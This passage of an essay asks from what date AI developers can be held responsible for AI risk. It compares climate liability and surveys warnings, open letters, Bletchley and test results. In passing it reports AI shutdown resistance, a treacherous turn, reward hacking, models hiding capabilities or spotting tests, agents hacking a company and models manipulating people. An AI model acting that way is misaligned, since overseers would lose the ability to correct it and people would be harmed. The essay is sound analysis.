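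He listed some exceptions. A machine might change its own goals to make a threat of retaliation believable, for instance, or a badly specified goal might lead it to do something useless, such as raising the number in its win counter without playing any chess. He thought careful design could prevent the harmful behaviour, so his talk gave developers a fairly specific list of things to guard against.

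The argument was theoretical, however, and he reported no experiments. The chess programs of 2008 did not try to stop anyone from unplugging them, and the theorem does not show that real systems will come to resemble the ideal agent. Some academics remained unconvinced ten years later. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, rejected the idea.

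The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these arguments together in his book *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014). David Chalmers had already given Good's argument a long philosophical analysis in *The Singularity*. Bostrom combined the intelligence explosion with Omohundro's drives and added that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, so nobody should assume that it would become kind as it became more intelligent. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is too strong to be corrected. If that can happen, good behaviour in tests is only weak evidence that a machine is safe.

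Much of this was older than Bostrom's book. Muehlhauser found a treacherous turn in a 1977 novel, Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1*, in which a computer program fakes its death to grow in secret. But after 2014 anyone building general AI could find the whole argument in a single book from a respected publisher, although Bostrom reported no new experiments.

### How the warnings looked at the time

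The obvious objection is that these were general warnings about machines nobody knew how to build. Someone working on speech recognition in 1990 could have read all of Turing, Wiener and Good without learning whether their own program was dangerous, or how much larger it would have to be to become dangerous.

The fear of machines was also familiar. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) introduced the subject to readers of *Fortune* with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines. A businessman who read the article could be forgiven for thinking this was the latest version of an old story.

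Most AI researchers didn't accept the premise either. TIME reported in 2023 that until quite recently most of them had dismissed the forecasts of Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who expected human-level AI by about 2028. The sceptics included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's models. According to Legg, both "thought I was pretty crazy". They doubted the date, not necessarily the danger, but people have little reason to take precautions against a machine they don't expect to see in their lifetimes. It is hard to blame ordinary engineers for not expecting human-level AI so soon when Hinton didn't expect it either.

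Supporters of an early start date can fairly reply that Arrhenius was in much the same position, but his example counts against them. In 1896 he worked out that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet, decades before anyone measured the effect, and few of his colleagues were persuaded. He expected the warming to take many centuries and thought people in cold countries would enjoy it. Good similarly misjudged the timing and wanted the machine built. Climate schemes that excuse ignorance do not start in 1896, so by the same standard a scheme for AI should not start in 1951 or 1965.

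The AI warnings were harder to check than Arrhenius's. He had measurements of how much heat carbon dioxide absorbs, and he used them to calculate a rise in temperature that other scientists could check. The AI writers had nothing similar to measure, and nobody could properly test Omohundro's predictions until there were systems capable of making plans. Physicists have since confirmed the mechanism Arrhenius described, but people still argue about how much of the case for AI risk was correct. Legg himself told TIME that later work had dealt with many of the difficulties the early writers foresaw, such as getting machines to understand human values.

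The warnings about AI were stronger in another respect. The people at the Memphis conference were trying to build what Omohundro was warning them about, whereas factory owners in 1896 weren't trying to change the climate and had no reason to read a Swedish chemist's paper about it. A company whose stated aim is to build general AI can't credibly say it thought general AI was impossible. It can still say it thought general AI would be safe, but then one can ask what it did to find out.

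### Founders who took the warnings seriously

Some founders could not plead ignorance of the risk. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (Legg, 2008), ended by discussing the wider implications of superintelligent machines, and in 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build general AI. In an interview the following year, he called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018 and 50% by 2028.

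The interviewer also asked how likely human extinction was if AI were done badly. Legg said the chance of it happening within about a year of human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and that he didn't think anyone had a good estimate. He thought awareness of the risk was too low. He also feared that if mainstream researchers began to worry, companies or governments might panic and start an arms race.

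The field's doubts don't excuse a founder who believed all this, just as a walker who thinks a slope is about to give way isn't excused because everyone else thinks it is solid. The vagueness of Legg's estimate doesn't matter much, since even the lowest figure he mentioned was one in twenty.

Legg did give a reason for carrying on. He saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because it is hard to make something safe before anyone understands what it is or how it will work, and he thought abstract analysis without that understanding would be "very shaky". This may well be right, but it is a justification for taking a risk, and people sometimes have to pay for damage they were justified in causing. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker has done nothing wrong but still owes the owner for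 the furniture.

DeepMind's sale to Google in January 2014 is further evidence that its founders were worried at least about misuse. SlashGear's *Google's acquisition of AI startup DeepMind reportedly leads to ethics board plans* said that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to decide how it could use the technology, and that DeepMind had reportedly pushed for this. The claim about the board came from two unnamed sources, and an ethics board could have been mainly about privacy. Bostrom later told The Guardian that the board was meant to focus on long-term issues, though he said he didn't know what was happening inside the company. DeepMind declined to give the newspaper any details.

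If the reports are accurate, they matter for Google as well as DeepMind, because in accepting this condition Google heard from the people who knew the technology best that it needed special oversight. Google would find it hard to argue that nobody had raised the subject before 2014. It was also much larger than DeepMind and had far more money to spend on training models.

The evidence about Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, is harder to interpret. MIRI (2014), a research institute devoted to the dangers of advanced AI, published a summary of an October 2013 meeting about its strategy. Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, was one of the five people there. MIRI's edited transcript opens with another participant saying that he, Amodei and a third person often thought MIRI's strategy was bad. Amodei suggested that people who were only asking a machine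 questions could always shut it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied that the machine might answer that the earth would be destroyed if they did.

So Amodei knew the argument well enough to dispute it years before Anthropic existed. The exchange alone doesn't show whether he believed it, but he could hardly claim the idea was new to him when Anthropic trained its first model. Starting the count in 2023 would exempt the company's earlier work, even though one of its founders had been discussing the danger a decade before.

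These examples suggest a separate start date for each firm, depending on what its founders believed, rather than one date for the whole field. For DeepMind, that would cover everything it has ever built. Awkwardly, people who worried about the risk and said so would bear more responsibility than those who never thought about it. Legg is easy to hold to account because he answered an interviewer's questions in 2011. A founder who privately agreed with him but said nothing in public would be held less responsible, at least until someone obtained the founder's emails.

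## Counting from the open letters of 2015

A public letter is a better basis for a start date than a founder's private beliefs, because anyone in the field can read it and its signers are named. The case for counting from 2015 is that an open letter that January brought the warning to the whole field, and many of its signers went on to build today's models.

### The January letter

The Future of Life Institute released the open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* on 11 January 2015, a week after its Puerto Rico conference on the future of AI. The letter says that AI is progressing steadily and will probably affect society more and more. It says the benefits could be huge, and mentions the end of disease and poverty. It recommends more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

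This is a very mild warning. The only hint of danger is a phrase about avoiding "potential pitfalls", which the signatories didn't name. They didn't mention extinction or losing control of a machine, and they didn't ask anyone to slow down.

The details are in an attached document of the same name, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) drafted with comments from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and many others. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Much of the document is about near-term matters such as unemployment, privacy and who should pay when a self-driving car crashes. It also gives a simpler example of the problem Wiener described with his bottle factory. A robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt repeatedly.

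The part on long-term research is much closer to a warning. It repeats Omohundro's argument about AI systems avoiding shutdown and gathering resources, and adds that a very capable system might learn to manipulate its reward signal instead of doing its job. Russell and his co-authors suggested building "containers" for systems that might behave badly, and quoted a Stanford project that asked whether superintelligent machines could one day threaten humanity. They also quoted a 2009 panel of AI researchers that was sceptical about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research.

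Russell, Dewey and Tegmark justified work on AI safety by comparing it to home insurance. If a $300,000 house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destroyed by fire each year, the expected loss is $300 a year, so it makes sense to pay about that much for insurance even though the house will almost certainly not burn down. Likewise, they argued, the chance of building human-level AI in the foreseeable future only has to be "non-negligible" to justify a modest investment in safety. They thought few researchers would say with great confidence that it was negligible, since the physicist Ernest Rutherford had wrongly dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933.

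But the comparison leaves out who creates the risk and who bears it. A homeowner insures their own house against a fire that someone or something else will probably start, whereas an AI developer would be starting a fire that would also burn other people's houses. The document treats advanced AI as something that might happen to the world, and never says that its readers are imposing a risk on anyone.

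### Who signed

All three founders of DeepMind signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, Geoffrey Hinton and Peter Norvig of Google; Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory; and Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft. A senior researcher from IBM, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang also signed. Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most developers now use to train their models. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who now run OpenAI and Anthropic, are not on the institute's list of prominent signatories, and neither is anyone from a Chinese company.

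The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge counted just over 70 initial signatories in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) listed coverage in *Wired*, the *Financial Times* and a dozen other outlets. By the end of the year, when the field's own *AI Magazine* printed the letter, nearly 7,000 people had signed. A researcher at a big Western laboratory could hardly have missed the letter, so it gave much better notice than a talk in Memphis or an interview with Shane Legg.

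The signatures are harder to interpret. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both signed, although Legg recalled that they had thought his forecasts crazy. LeCun, who later became one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens human survival, also signed. The letter was popular partly because its wording was mild enough for a sceptic to agree with.

Still, signatories had some reason to know what the organisers were worried about. *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (University of Washington, 2015) described the institute that week as focusing on the potential risks of human-level AI. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that Musk also gave the institute $10 million for the kind of research the letter called for.

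### The July letter on weapons

The institute released another letter on 28 July 2015, at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. It was about weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) predicted that such weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". Because the materials are cheap, it predicted that every major army would have them soon after the first one did, and that terrorists and dictators would follow. It called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. A copy distributed by Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists the number of signatories as 2,981 AI and robotics researchers, including Hassabis, and 17,190 others.

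This letter is a far better warning than the January one. It names the harm, says roughly when to expect it and asks governments to ban something specific. But it warns about weapons that are dangerous because they do what their owners want, whereas Russell, Dewey and Tegmark mostly worried about machines doing what nobody wants. The July letter would be a good reason to count a company's work on weapons from 2015. It gave little warning to someone training a general-purpose model, even one that people might later misuse, because the signatories objected to a type of weapon and took care to praise AI research in general.

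### Altman, OpenAI and Amodei

The best evidence about what developers knew in 2015 comes from Altman, who was then president of Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups. Early that year he wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He expected a machine that was indifferent to people and destroyed them while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without ill will. He had learned as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted. He recommended Bostrom's book, and he described the belief that such machines would be very dangerous but were certainly far off as "sloppy, dangerous thinking".

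In a follow-up post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman called on every government to regulate the technology. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) reported the post in the first week of March. Altman suggested that companies should regularly show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, he suggested, governments might require developers to work only on computers with no network connection, or to have a person approve each step when software improves itself. He thought the danger was probably still decades away, but wanted intensive safety research to start immediately.

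Altman then decided to build AI himself. In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and concluded that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In another email that November, which OpenAI later published, he planned bylaws for the organisation, which had not yet been announced and had nothing to release. They would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

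OpenAI (2015) introduced itself publicly on 11 December, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs and Sutskever as research director. The announcement called current AI impressive but narrow, and said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". Conn (2015) posted a copy the same day in *OpenAI Announced*. That copy says AI should be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", but the sentence on OpenAI's website now ends "as possible". The change is small, but anyone using a company's old statements as evidence should look for copies the company doesn't control.

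OpenAI has little basis for pleading ignorance. Its co-chair had described the danger in print, and explained how it would arise, nine months before the organisation existed. He believed the machines would be built anyway. Like Legg's reason for carrying on, that belief may justify taking the risk, but it doesn't show that he was unaware of it.

The evidence about Amodei also gets stronger. In 2013 he had only disputed the argument with MIRI. In 2015 Altman thanked him "especially" for reading drafts of both posts, and the following year he was a lead author of a paper on the subject. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They defined an accident as harm that nobody intended and that results from a poorly designed AI system, and described five problems using an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

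- The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to finish (side effects).
- It covers up a mess instead of cleaning it, because its reward depends on seeing no mess (reward hacking).
- It throws away something valuable because nobody has time to check all its decisions (scalable oversight).
- It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It uses methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

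Amodei and colleagues avoided discussing superintelligence because they thought it led to speculation. They called small accidents "a very concrete threat", but found the risk of larger ones "more difficult to gauge". Their descriptions held up well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examined three of their five problems and found a real-world case that fitted each.

### Was it clear enough?

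Climate schemes start in 1990 because of the IPCC's report, an assessment that governments had requested. A volunteer-run charity organised the January letter, and no government adopted it. The following year, the American government concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy" (quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, 2016). The officials reasoned that the best preparation was to work on existing security, privacy and safety problems, which the government should do whether or not the fears were justified.

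The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose president had signed the January letter, told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. A developer who read all this in 2016 could reasonably have concluded that there was no hurry.

But this excuse is weaker for the leading companies. The officials based their view that general AI was at least decades away on "the current consensus of the private-sector expert community", so the companies can't treat it as independent support for their own view. The officials' report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, only 24 years later. It noted that the pace of progress had surprised experts. The best program's error rate on a popular image-recognition test had fallen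 from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody in 2015 had built anything like today's large language models. Nearly all of them rely on the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. The warnings of 2015 and 2016 were mainly about machines that act in the world, such as robots and game-playing programs. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) said that systems which only give people recommendations, such as speech systems, usually have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". Someone training a program to predict text in 2018 could have read that paper, the best on safety then available, and felt fairly safe. The excuse stopped working when companies began connecting language models to other software and letting them carry out tasks alone, because the paper had given growing autonomy as a reason to expect more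 serious accidents.

If notice has to mention catastrophe, a better start date is January 2017, when the institute followed its Puerto Rico conference with one at Asilomar, California. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed, call for planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of AI's risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks". They also call for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves, and for cooperation among developers so that competition doesn't lead them to cut corners on safety. Another principle makes the people who build advanced AI responsible for shaping the moral implications of its use and misuse, but none of the 23 principles mentions paying for damage.

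### A duty to investigate

Supporters of the 2015 start date can reply that people don't sign a call for safety research on something they are sure is safe. The signatories may not have known that AI was dangerous, but they accepted that it might be and that someone should find out. The January letter is like a sign on the mountain path marking the slope as unsurveyed. The sign doesn't show that the rock is loose, but it gives walkers a reason to check before they kick any stones. Some of these walkers had helped to put up the sign. If they carried on without checking, their ignorance was culpable.

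The letter's drafters seem to have accepted something like this. A year later, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published a version of the research document as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. In it, they wrote that AI researchers have a duty "to ensure that the future impact is beneficial". That is a stronger demand than investigating, and the thousands who had signed the letter in 2015 had not agreed to it.

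A duty to investigate is easier to defend, but it doesn't by itself create a duty to pay, because a developer who looked carefully and found nothing would again be excusably ignorant. Some companies did look. DeepMind worked with Bostrom's institute at Oxford on how to stop a learning system from resisting interruption, and Google and OpenAI let their staff write *Concrete Problems*. These researchers found a list of unsolved problems, so from mid-2016 their employers could no longer say that they had checked and seen no cause for concern.

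If a company didn't investigate the risks, we have to ask what it would have found. For systems that act on their own, it would probably have found much the same problems as everyone else. For programs that only produced text, an honest investigation in 2015 might well have been reassuring, in which case failing to investigate made no difference to what the company knew. Counting everything from 2015 would hold companies equally responsible for both kinds of work, although the evidence from that time is much stronger for systems that act on their own.

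## Counting from 2023 or later

The case for a later start date is that ignorance stops being an excuse only when experts, companies and governments publicly agree that a danger is real, as they did about the climate with the IPCC's report. Many researchers signed a letter about AI in 2015, but it may be unreasonable to expect a company, let alone a whole country, to act on every such letter. The nearest thing to a public agreement about AI emerged in 2023.

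### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They wrote that AI systems able to compete with people "can pose profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

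This was far blunter than the letter the institute had circulated eight years earlier. The new letter cited twelve books and papers on the risks, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to research on the harm that language models can do, so a developer who doubted the claim could look up the reasons. The signatories also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get an independent review before training a new system, and replied, "That point is now." They also asked for "liability for AI-caused harm", which the Asilomar principles had not mentioned.

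Yoshua Bengio signed the open letter on 29 March, according to his research institute's announcement, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (Mila, 2023). The letter has since collected 31,810 signatures. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and none of the three companies announced a pause. The letter is good evidence that they had heard the warning, but it doesn't show that they agreed with it.

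Two months later they did agree with a shorter text. On 30 May, a non-profit called the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories of the *Statement on AI Risk* include Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run the three laboratories. Shane Legg, Ilya Sutskever and Microsoft's chief technology officer also signed, as did several Chinese academics and two co-founders of xAI, the company Elon Musk launched that summer. The centre confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

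Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio are probably the most important people to consider when choosing the date. Both had once thought Legg's forecasts crazy, but by the middle of 2023 they had signed a sentence about human extinction. Yann LeCun, at Facebook's parent company Meta, was still unpersuaded, and *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers' announcement, noted that no Meta executives had signed. That doesn't excuse Meta, because a company that dismisses a warning still knows about it.

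The centre wrote that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. In philosophy and game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. Before May 2023, an engineer who worried in private might have expected colleagues to laugh, and a company's leaders could tell themselves that their rivals had no such worries. Afterwards, both beliefs were much harder to hold, though people had learned about each other's views rather than anything new about AI.

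Like the 2015 home-insurance comparison, the sentence leaves out who creates the risk, so a company could sign it and still believe that taxpayers should pay to guard against that risk.

### The Bletchley Declaration

Governments were more specific about who was responsible. On 1 November 2023, at a summit in Bletchley Park, the UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries and the European Union had agreed on a joint declaration. They included the United States and China, as well as several countries that had not yet built much frontier AI, such as India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. New Zealand joined the following year.

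*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems", including by testing them.

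This comes closer than any earlier text to the kind of notice that Moellendorf thought strict liability requires, because it tells developers that the responsibility is theirs. But it doesn't tell them that they will have to pay if something goes wrong. A company that read it as a duty to test its models carefully, and did so, could fairly say that it had done what the governments asked.

How much the governments agreed on is debatable. In the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the British hosts said the declaration recognised a "shared consensus" on opportunities and risks, whereas a minister's statement to the UK Parliament more modestly described the understanding as "initial". The word "potential" also allowed twenty-eight countries to agree that a catastrophe was possible without having to say how likely it was.

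### The closest match to the IPCC

The governments at Bletchley had no international scientific assessment to rely on. They asked for one at the summit, and Bengio led it. With climate change, scientists reported first, in 1990, and governments signed the convention in 1992.

The first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) produced the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed it, so they can hardly claim to be unaware of its contents.

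In some ways the report represents weaker agreement than the IPCC's reports do. Government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. The panel that advised Bengio gave only technical feedback, the writers had full discretion over the content, and the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that the British government commissioned the report and houses its secretariat in the government's AI Security Institute. The report lists China among the countries that nominated someone to the panel, but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. All this probably made it easier to write frankly, but it means no state has signed the findings.

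Bengio and colleagues distinguish documented harms from possible future ones. Criminals are known to use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, although nobody has good figures on how often. Attackers, some linked to governments, use AI in real cyber operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Whether AI will help attackers more than defenders is still uncertain. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological or chemical weapon. It is hard to judge how much the difficulty of obtaining materials would still hinder such a person.

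They are more cautious about loss of control, the danger that Wiener, Good and Bostrom wrote about. They define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Using evidence published before December 2025, they concluded that the systems of the time "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but were improving in relevant ways, such as working alone. Models had also become more likely to detect when someone was testing them. The 2025 edition had reported wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control was in the next several years.

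The IPCC's 1990 report left open how much warming would follow. Similarly, the January 2025 report by Bengio and colleagues gives good evidence that AI capabilities are growing and that some harm is already happening, but leaves open how bad the worst harm could be. A developer might object that a report with so many open questions can't be the equivalent of the IPCC's, but if similar evidence was enough for climate, January 2025 is the best match for 1990.

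A start date of 2025 seems too late because it comes 14 months after the Bletchley Declaration. By 2024, a developer's chief executive had signed a statement about extinction and its government had agreed that a catastrophe was possible, so it is hard to see what the developer could have been excusably ignorant of.

### Waiting for a measurement

One could also object that everything from 2023 was only opinion. By 1990 climate scientists had more than thirty years of direct readings of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2023 nobody had shown that any existing model could cause a catastrophe, and GPT-4, the limit set in the pause letter, didn't cause one. On this argument, the count should begin when a test first shows that a model is dangerous.

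For hacking, that moment has arguably arrived. The British government's AI Security Institute builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range, Zero Energy, without human help. This newer range had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

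Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 worth of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

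The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. The result therefore shows what somebody could do with an unguarded copy of the model, not what OpenAI's customers can do. The test still measured a dangerous ability, and its result supports OpenAI's own judgement. The company rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability when it launched the model in November, so it cannot claim ignorance of that ability in anything it does with the model from then on.

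But the date of a measurement depends partly on the people doing the measuring. Zero Energy took five months to build, and an equally hard range built earlier might have produced an earlier date. Forecasts are no more reliable. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone, judged by how long the same tasks take a human expert. If that length doubles every *d* months, then:

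growth in one year = 2^(12/*d*)

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate for tasks that models complete 80% of the time was a doubling every 4.7 months, or nearly 6 times a year, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes newer models exceeding even that rate. A developer who planned around the first estimate would have expected any given level of danger much later than it came.

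There is no comparable result for misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In August 2026 Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards or training methods. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from the report.

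A developer could argue from this that the start date still lies in the future, because if the risk was low even in 2026, nobody was imposing much of it in 2019. That may be true of each model taken alone, but METR's reason is not very reassuring. If an inspector passes a car with doubtful brakes because its engine is too weak to go fast, while the owner is fitting a bigger engine, the owner can't later claim that the inspection showed there was nothing to worry about.

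Measurements of this kind are also hard for outsiders to check. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research. METR could not be sure even after seeing a great deal of private data. It disclosed in a companion study, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. If the count began with the first measured danger, the company whose responsibility was being counted would often control the evidence for the start date.

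The tests may also be getting worse at finding danger. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities it tracks are becoming harder to measure. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that we have no settled methods for telling whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on the existing tests. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may be better at hiding their capabilities than the company believes.

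The most serious problem with waiting for a measurement is that it rewards a developer for not testing. A company that ran no tests would have no start date, even though its ignorance would be culpable.

### If the risk is still unproven

Some researchers doubt that there is a catastrophic risk to measure. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI resembles electricity or the internet. It may change a great deal, but slowly, because organisations take a long time to adopt and adapt to new tools. They have since stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane. They expect accidents and misuse, and want societies to cope better with both.

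Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and that more research could settle it. They think it may turn out like the asteroid that astronomers, early in 2025, gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further observations soon ruled out a collision. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that a system that badly misunderstood its instructions would fail at small tasks first, so nobody would trust it with large ones.

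They have not proposed a start date, but their view suggests that none has arrived yet for catastrophic risk, since nobody can be blamed for ignoring a danger that may not exist. This is a reasonable argument against charging anyone for a catastrophe in advance. It is a weaker argument against charging anyone for the money that developers and governments already spend to find out whether the danger is real. If a company had launched the asteroid, most people would have expected it to pay for the telescopes, even after the asteroid missed.

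Narayanan and Kapoor's view also leaves a start date for lesser harms, and some of these have become more serious since they wrote the essay. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) mentions hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models manipulating people on the internet. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these are the small failures they predicted, and that the companies responded to them. Cotra reports that both companies have since slowed part of their training to improve safety. Benton nonetheless thinks the industry is "on track to impose an unprecedented level of risk on society".

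Both sceptics doubt the worst outcomes, yet they also contributed to the 2026 safety report, Kapoor as one of its writers and Narayanan as a senior adviser. Public agreement required a common account of the evidence, which the report provided, but did not require everyone to share the same fears.

### What the signatories already knew

Agreement usually comes later than the evidence, and in this case it came long after the people agreeing had formed their beliefs. Altman had said much the same on his blog in 2015 and Legg in an interview in 2011, so both knew before 2023 that AI might be dangerous.

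A count from 2023 would still excuse everything they had built before then. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so a count based on training dates would leave out the model that prompted the pause letter. A 2026 start date would excuse several more years of work by the people who understood the danger best.

Baer and colleagues accepted a similar result for climate when they chose 1990, although they knew that presidential advisers had heard the warnings decades earlier. They had good reason to, because most of the people who burned the coal and oil were drivers, householders and factory workers, and it would have been unfair to judge them by what a few officials knew. But a small number of companies build frontier AI, and they employ many of the world's experts on what it can do, so a test of wide public knowledge is very generous to them.

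The test makes more sense for countries. If a government has to pay part of the cost, the money comes from taxpayers, who had little chance of hearing about the risk before 2023 and no say in what the laboratories did. In November of that year, their governments signed a statement acknowledging that catastrophe was possible. One could therefore count from 2023 for countries and from an earlier year for the firms whose leaders had already described the danger.

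Tying the date to agreement would also give companies a reason not to agree. The extinction statement was useful because the heads of rival laboratories were willing to sign it. If signing had set the date from which their companies were held responsible, their lawyers would probably have advised against it.

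## Counting only from the first binding law

A law binds companies whether or not they agree with the reasons for it, so tying the start date to a law would not punish anyone for speaking frankly about the danger. Some philosophers defend this kind of date for climate change, arguing that nobody is liable for emissions unless they broke a legitimate legal rule already in force. If they are right, it would be unfair to hold AI developers liable for anything they did before the first binding law, however many warnings they had heard.

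### Why a law might have to come first

Governments knew by the 1990s that greenhouse gases did harm, but in Paul Bou-Habib's version of the argument, they could not work out how much they were entitled to emit. To do so, a government needed to know how much the whole world could safely release and how to divide that amount fairly, and people still disagree about the division. A country that exceeded its fair share was therefore excusably ignorant that it had done so, unless its emissions were plainly excessive. The Kyoto Protocol, whose targets began to apply in 2008, gave governments rules to follow. Starting the count in 2008 instead of 1990 would leave out about 124 billion tonnes of carbon.

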